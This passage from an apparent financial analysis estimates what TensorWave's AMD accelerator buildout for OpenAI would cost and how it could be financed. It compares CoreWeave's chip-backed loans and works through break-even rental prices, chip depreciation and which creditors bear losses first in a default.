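That is probably well above what TensorWave will pay. The Ohio total is for a whole campus that will run on Nvidia's chips, whereas TensorWave leases its space and buys from AMD. At the price Meta seems to be paying, the roughly 134,000 accelerators for OpenAI's sites would cost about $4.6 billion. The Next Platform estimated that accelerators made up 66% of the equipment cost of TensorWave's 2025 cluster. At that share, all the equipment for OpenAI's sites would cost about $7 billion, or $52,000 per accelerator. The $350 million round would cover 5% of the $7 billion.

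The $7 billion estimate could easily be too low. It is based on a press figure for what Meta may spend, and Meta may have got a lower price than TensorWave can get. The calculations below use this estimate, but also show the results if the equipment costs twice as much.

### Borrowing against chips and contracts

Neoclouds fill most of the gap with loans. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The neocloud signs a take-or-pay contract with a customer for several years.
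2. It sets up a separate company that buys the machines, holds the customer's contract and borrows the money.
3. The neocloud puts in its own cash first. Lenders release the rest in stages as the machines arrive.
4. The customer's payments go to the separate company, which pays its running costs and its lenders. The neocloud gets what is left.
5. The loan ends before the customer's contract does, so the lenders don't have to guess what old chips will be worth.
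6. If the borrower misses its payments, the lenders can take over the machines and the contract.

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders size loans so that the cash a project generates is at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due in the same period. A project that owes $100 million a year must therefore have at least $130 million left after running costs. In practice, this means lenders provide 70–80% of the cost of the equipment and owners provide the rest. Owners with excellent credit can put in a little less. SpaceX, which all three major agencies rate investment grade, is paying 15% up front in its new lease of accelerators, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

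The interest rate depends mainly on the customer's credit, because the customer's payments repay the loan. Lenders raise the rate to cover the risk that the neocloud fails to deliver working machines, in which case the customer may not have to pay.

A young company has trouble getting started under these rules. Lenders want to see a contract, customers want to see money for the equipment deposits, and landlords want to see both. Nishball and colleagues also found that inference companies refuse to sign for longer than a year, while most lenders want five-year contracts. Fireworks AI, one of the two customers TensorWave named in June, is an inference company. Such customers may pay well, but TensorWave can't borrow much against a one-year contract.

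### CoreWeave's three loans

CoreWeave, the largest of the Nvidia neoclouds, took out three chip-backed loans in 2026 that show how much the customer matters. It disclosed the terms of the first in March (CoreWeave, 2026), and its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms of the second, from May. It announced the third in August (CoreWeave, 2026). All three have floating rates, set at a fixed margin above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The effective rates, from Cape Fear Advisors, are higher than this because they include fees and discounts.

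| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers behind the loan | Meta | two large companies without investment-grade ratings | several AI, finance and technology companies |
| Margin over SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Effective rate | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| CoreWeave's own liability | only for "bad acts" | full | full |
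| Minimum ratio of cash to loan payments | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | September 2031 |

Meta's contracts made the March loan cheap. They are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), more than twice the loan. Part of the loan has a fixed rate of about 5.9%, compared with about 5% on Meta's own five-year bonds. Nishball and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.9 percentage points to CoreWeave's execution risk. The lenders still limited CoreWeave to about $7.5 billion at first, with the rest available once the equipment is running steadily.

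For the May loan, CoreWeave had to promise to repay the debt itself if the separate company couldn't, and it still paid twice the margin. The August loan is also weaker because it lasts about five years while the customers' contracts average only three, so lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing them or finding new customers. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the banks first marketed the loan at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points. Lenders were not eager at that price, and the margin rose. The shorter contracts don't account for all of the increase, since CoreWeave's shares had roughly halved since June and investors may have become more cautious about the company as a whole.

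Borrowing without collateral is also expensive for CoreWeave. In April it sold unsecured notes, which give lenders no claim on particular chips, at 9.75%. The company will not issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current rates, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). It plans another loan tied to customer contracts instead, at 7% to 7.5%.

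These loans have let CoreWeave grow very fast. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September, up from about $25 billion in March. Revenue in the third quarter was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier. But interest cost $846 million, four times its operating income, and CoreWeave lost $709 million. It has $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, so it may be losing money only because it has to build before customers pay. But the losses also leave it with little ability to absorb late payments or cancellations.

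### What TensorWave can borrow

TensorWave has not announced any loans, and its June announcement mentions only the sale of shares. But it has probably had other funding, because even the lowest estimate of its MI325X cluster's cost exceeds what investors had put in by then. Loans, equipment leases, supplier credit or advance payments from customers could have made up the difference.

Magnetar led a $221 million equity investment in CoreWeave in April 2023. A few months later, it and Blackstone led CoreWeave's first large chip-backed loan, of $2.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors puts the effective rate on that loan at 15%. Magnetar could become a lender to TensorWave too, as it did at CoreWeave, though it has announced no such plan. Its experience makes its investment in TensorWave a better sign than a newcomer's would be. But the CoreWeave loan paid its lenders very well for the risk, and TensorWave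 would have to pay the interest on a similar loan.

TensorWave now resembles CoreWeave in 2023 more than CoreWeave today. Its main customer, OpenAI, is closest to the companies behind the May loan, which cost 9% even with a full guarantee from CoreWeave. A guarantee from TensorWave is worth much less. Lenders also have little experience with AMD chips as collateral. Goldman Sachs's $300 million loan to Crusoe was the first known case, according to 3DTested's *AMD's AI chips to be used as debt collateral*. Without outside support, TensorWave seems likely to pay between 9% and 15%. By comparison, Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* reports a margin of only 3 points for Lambda, another private neocloud, on a loan backed by a contract with an investment-grade customer.

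If lenders provided 75% of the $7 billion, TensorWave would borrow $5.25 billion. With equal payments over five years, it would owe $1.42 billion a year at 11% and $1.28 billion at 7%. A guarantee from AMD that lowered the rate from 11% to 7% would save TensorWave about $140 million a year.

TensorWave would have to provide the other $1.75 billion, which is five times the size of the June round. It could sell more shares. Raising another $1.4 billion at June's valuation would mean selling almost half the company, but the OpenAI contract should have raised the share price. TensorWave could also ask OpenAI to pay in advance, as other neoclouds ask their customers to do. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from its customers in three months.

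### What an hour has to cost

The lowest hourly rent at which an accelerator pays for itself is

(yearly repayment of the equipment + hosting + operations) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours rented).

For an MI455X at one of OpenAI's sites, the yearly costs might be:

- **Equipment:** $11,940. This repays $52,000 in equal payments over six years, with a 10% return for lenders and shareholders together.
- **Hosting:** $8,300. Each accelerator and its share of the rack use 3.4 kilowatts, and the rent is the same as in Texas.
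- **Operations:** $4,500. This is an assumption, made up of $2,600 for electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and $1,900 for staff, repairs and insurance. Landlords usually bill electricity separately, but the Texas rent may have included some of it.

The total is $24,740 a year. If OpenAI pays for every hour, as a take-or-pay contract would require, the break-even rent is $2.82 an hour. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

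| Assumption | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| 10% return, six years, every hour rented | $2.82 |
| 90% of hours rented | $3.14 |
| 70% of hours rented | $4.03 |
| 7% return | $2.71 |
| 15% return | $3.03 |
| Equipment lasts four years | $3.33 |
| Equipment costs twice as much | $4.19 |

Idle hours hurt TensorWave more than anything else it can influence, because nearly all its costs continue when nobody is using the machines. Losing 30% of the hours raises the break-even rent by 43%, while increasing the return from 7% to 15% raises it by 12%. Interest still matters a lot to shareholders because profits are small compared with revenue. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% would cut a neocloud's pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%.

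The Next Web wrote that AMD's backing gives TensorWave cheaper access to chips. Neither company has disclosed a discount, but each 10% cut in the accelerators' price would lower the break-even rent by about 9 cents.

At $2.82 an hour, OpenAI would pay about $20 billion over six years. Nishball and colleagues put the July market rate for Nvidia's GB300, an older chip than the MI455X, at about $4 an hour on a six-year contract. If OpenAI is paying close to that, TensorWave has a good margin, unless the equipment costs nearly twice the estimate. But OpenAI had plenty of bargaining power, so it may well be paying less.

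### What customers pay

Rents for AMD's chips are hard to track because few companies publish them. gpu-cost.pages.dev's *AMD Instinct MI300X rental price per hour* (2026) lists Vultr's June prices for all three chips that TensorWave has bought. For Nvidia's H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares advertised prices with those in actual deals. The implied prices for newer chips in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) are estimates, not records of deals.

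| Chip | Rent per hour | Kind of price | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | $1.85 | Vultr's list price | June |
| AMD MI325X | $2.00 | Vultr's list price | June |
| AMD MI355X | $2.59 | Vultr's list price | June and July |
| AMD MI355X | $2.95 | TensorWave's list price | July |
| Nvidia H100 | $2.74 | index of actual deals | October |
| Nvidia H100 | $3.53 | median advertised price | October |
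| Nvidia GB300 | about $4.00 | six-year contract | July |
| Nvidia GB300 | $6.75 | one-year contract, SemiAnalysis's estimate | July |
| Nvidia B200 | $9.52 | implied price | November |
| Nvidia B300 | $10.85 | implied price | November |

AMD's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. In June the MI300X rented for about a third less than customers paid for an H100 in October. GYGO's *2026 GPU Showdown* (2026), a cloud vendor's guide from February, put the discount at 15–25%. The MI355X appears to rent for less than a third as much as the B200, but the two prices differ too much in date and type for that ratio to be reliable. AMD's rents may also have risen since the summer.

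Rents for Nvidia's chips seem to have held firm or risen in the second half of the year. Nishball and colleagues described a seller's market in July, with a few neoclouds asking short-term customers to pay for the whole contract in advance. In the last week of November, implied prices rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell for the B300. There is too little data on AMD rents to establish a trend. Vultr's price for the MI355X was the same in June and July, and its $2.00 price for the MI325X is 11% below TensorWave's 2025 asking price.

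TensorWave's existing MI325X cluster cost somewhere between $31,250 and $44,600 per accelerator, and each accelerator uses about 1.4 kilowatts of power in total. With the other assumptions as before, the break-even rent is $1.45 to $1.80 an hour if customers rent every hour, and $2.07 to $2.57 if they rent 70% of the hours. At Vultr's price of $2.00, TensorWave would have to rent out between 72% and 90% of the hours to cover its costs. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of an MI325X at $1.10 an hour for a giant cloud company, which can buy and borrow more cheaply. This suggests that TensorWave paid closer to the lower price.

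The same page gives $1.50 for the MI355X. If TensorWave's costs exceed a giant's by the same proportion as for the MI325X, it needs about $2.00 to $2.45 per hour on the MI355X. At its list price of $2.95, it could cover that with some machines idle. But H100 customers pay 22% less than the advertised price, and the same discount would reduce TensorWave's price to $2.29. It would then need to rent out its machines for at least 86% of the hours to break even, and at the upper end of the cost range it would lose money even with every machine rented.

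### How fast accelerators lose value

Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years a company expects to use it. The length of that period has a large effect on profit, and CoreWeave extended it from five years to six in 2023. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reports that the company had $46.7 billion of property and equipment, mostly accelerators. If all of that were in use, depreciation would be about $1.9 billion a quarter over six years and $2.9 billion over four. The difference is nearly five times CoreWeave's operating income for the third quarter.

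Those who think accelerators last can point to the H100. Nvidia released it in late 2022, and customers still paid $2.74 an hour for one in October 2026. At that rate, a fully rented H100 brings in about $24,000 a year before costs. GYGO priced a new one at $25,000 to $35,000 in February. AMD's chips have held up too. Vultr was asking only 29% less for an MI300X than for an MI355X, which is a year and a half newer and has nearly twice the peak speed. CoreWeave also argues that lenders showed confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips by making the August loan, which outlasts the contracts behind it.

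Some investors, however, fear that newer accelerators will quickly make existing ones less valuable, Fortune reports. Lenders protect themselves against this risk. CoreWeave repays its May and August loans over about four and a half years, well short of the accelerators' assumed six-year life, and the August loan covers only 70% of the accelerators' cost. These terms may reflect doubt about the six-year life, though lenders might ask for them even if they fully believed in it.

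The sceptics' best evidence comes from performance tests. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*, for sessions with AI agents at 48 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.25 on the MI325X and $0.05 on the MI355X. The two chips came out eight months apart. To match the MI355X's cost per token on this task, an MI325X would have to cost its owner about 20 cents an hour in total, but its space in a data centre alone costs about 31 cents an hour at the Texas rate. A fully informed customer running only this model would not pay enough for an MI325X to cover the rent for that space.

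The hardware can explain only part of that gap. The MI355X produced about seven times as many tokens per hour as the older chip, but has only 1.9 times the peak 8-bit speed and 1.3 times the bandwidth. Much of the rest probably comes from software that engineers have tuned for the newer chip but not the older one. AMD's shortage of test machines makes this more likely, and means its old chips could lose value faster than Nvidia's. Better software could restore some of that value.

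Both sides can be right because a shortage keeps old chips in use. A customer who can't get an MI355X will pay for an MI325X, and Vultr charged only 23% less for it. If new chips became easy to get, rents for old ones could fall quickly towards the cost of power and space. High rents in 2026 are therefore good evidence that accelerators can earn money for four years during a shortage, but little evidence of how they would do in a glut.

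TensorWave's MI325Xs and MI355Xs are the most exposed to losses, since many of the customers renting them may be on short contracts. At OpenAI's sites, if TensorWave repays the loans within the six-year contract, the lenders won't lose money even if the MI455Xs are worthless when it ends.

### Who loses first

Suppose TensorWave borrows $5.25 billion at 10% for OpenAI's sites, repays it over five years, and puts in $1.75 billion of shareholders' money. If hosting and operating costs are as above, the hourly rent determines whether lenders and shareholders get paid.

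| Rent per accelerator-hour | Result |
|---|---|
| Above $3.05 | Everyone gets paid, and shareholders keep the rest. |
| $2.64 to $3.05 | Lenders get their payments, but the ratio of cash to loan payments is below 1.35. They may be able to stop payouts to shareholders or declare a default. |
| $1.46 to $2.64 | Landlords get their rent, but lenders don't get all of theirs unless a guarantor or TensorWave pays. |
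| Below $1.46 | The rent no longer covers hosting and operations, so landlords can lose too. |

Shareholders bear losses first, but investors in a funding round usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get money back before the founders and staff do. TensorWave has not published the terms of Magnetar's and AMD Ventures' investments.

A guarantor bears losses next, because it has to pay before the lender or landlord it protects loses anything. The guarantee doesn't protect shareholders. In Nishball and colleagues' example of Nvidia's support, the guaranteed income averages $2.36 an hour over six years. That covers the loan payments but leaves shareholders with a return of about zero or slightly less.

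If the contract fixes the rent, the larger danger is that OpenAI stops paying. Lease and loan payments in this example come to $6.8 million a day. The $350 million raised in June, if TensorWave still had all of it, would cover them for 51 days. Finding new customers for 134,000 accelerators would almost certainly take longer.

If OpenAI left after two years, TensorWave would still owe $3.4 billion on the loan, or about $25,700 per accelerator. The lenders could take the machines, but they would need to sell or rent them for about half their original cost to recover their money. Whether they could would depend on how quickly the machines lose value, which is disputed, and on whether the shortage had ended. OpenAI's departure might be a sign that it had. If the lenders didn't recover the full debt and TensorWave had guaranteed the loan, they could make claims on its other clusters. With a limited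 guarantee like the one on CoreWeave's March loan, TensorWave could hand over the machines and keep the rest of its business.

While the machines are running, TensorWave usually pays the landlord before its lenders, because a cluster without a building earns nothing. But the landlord has no claim on the chips, and in a bankruptcy TensorWave could abandon a 15-year lease. Under US law, the landlord could then claim at most three years' worth of future rent, and it would share whatever TensorWave had left with other unsecured creditors. Those could include OpenAI, if it had paid in advance for computing that TensorWave never delivered. The landlord would still own a building with power, which keeps its value better than the chips do.
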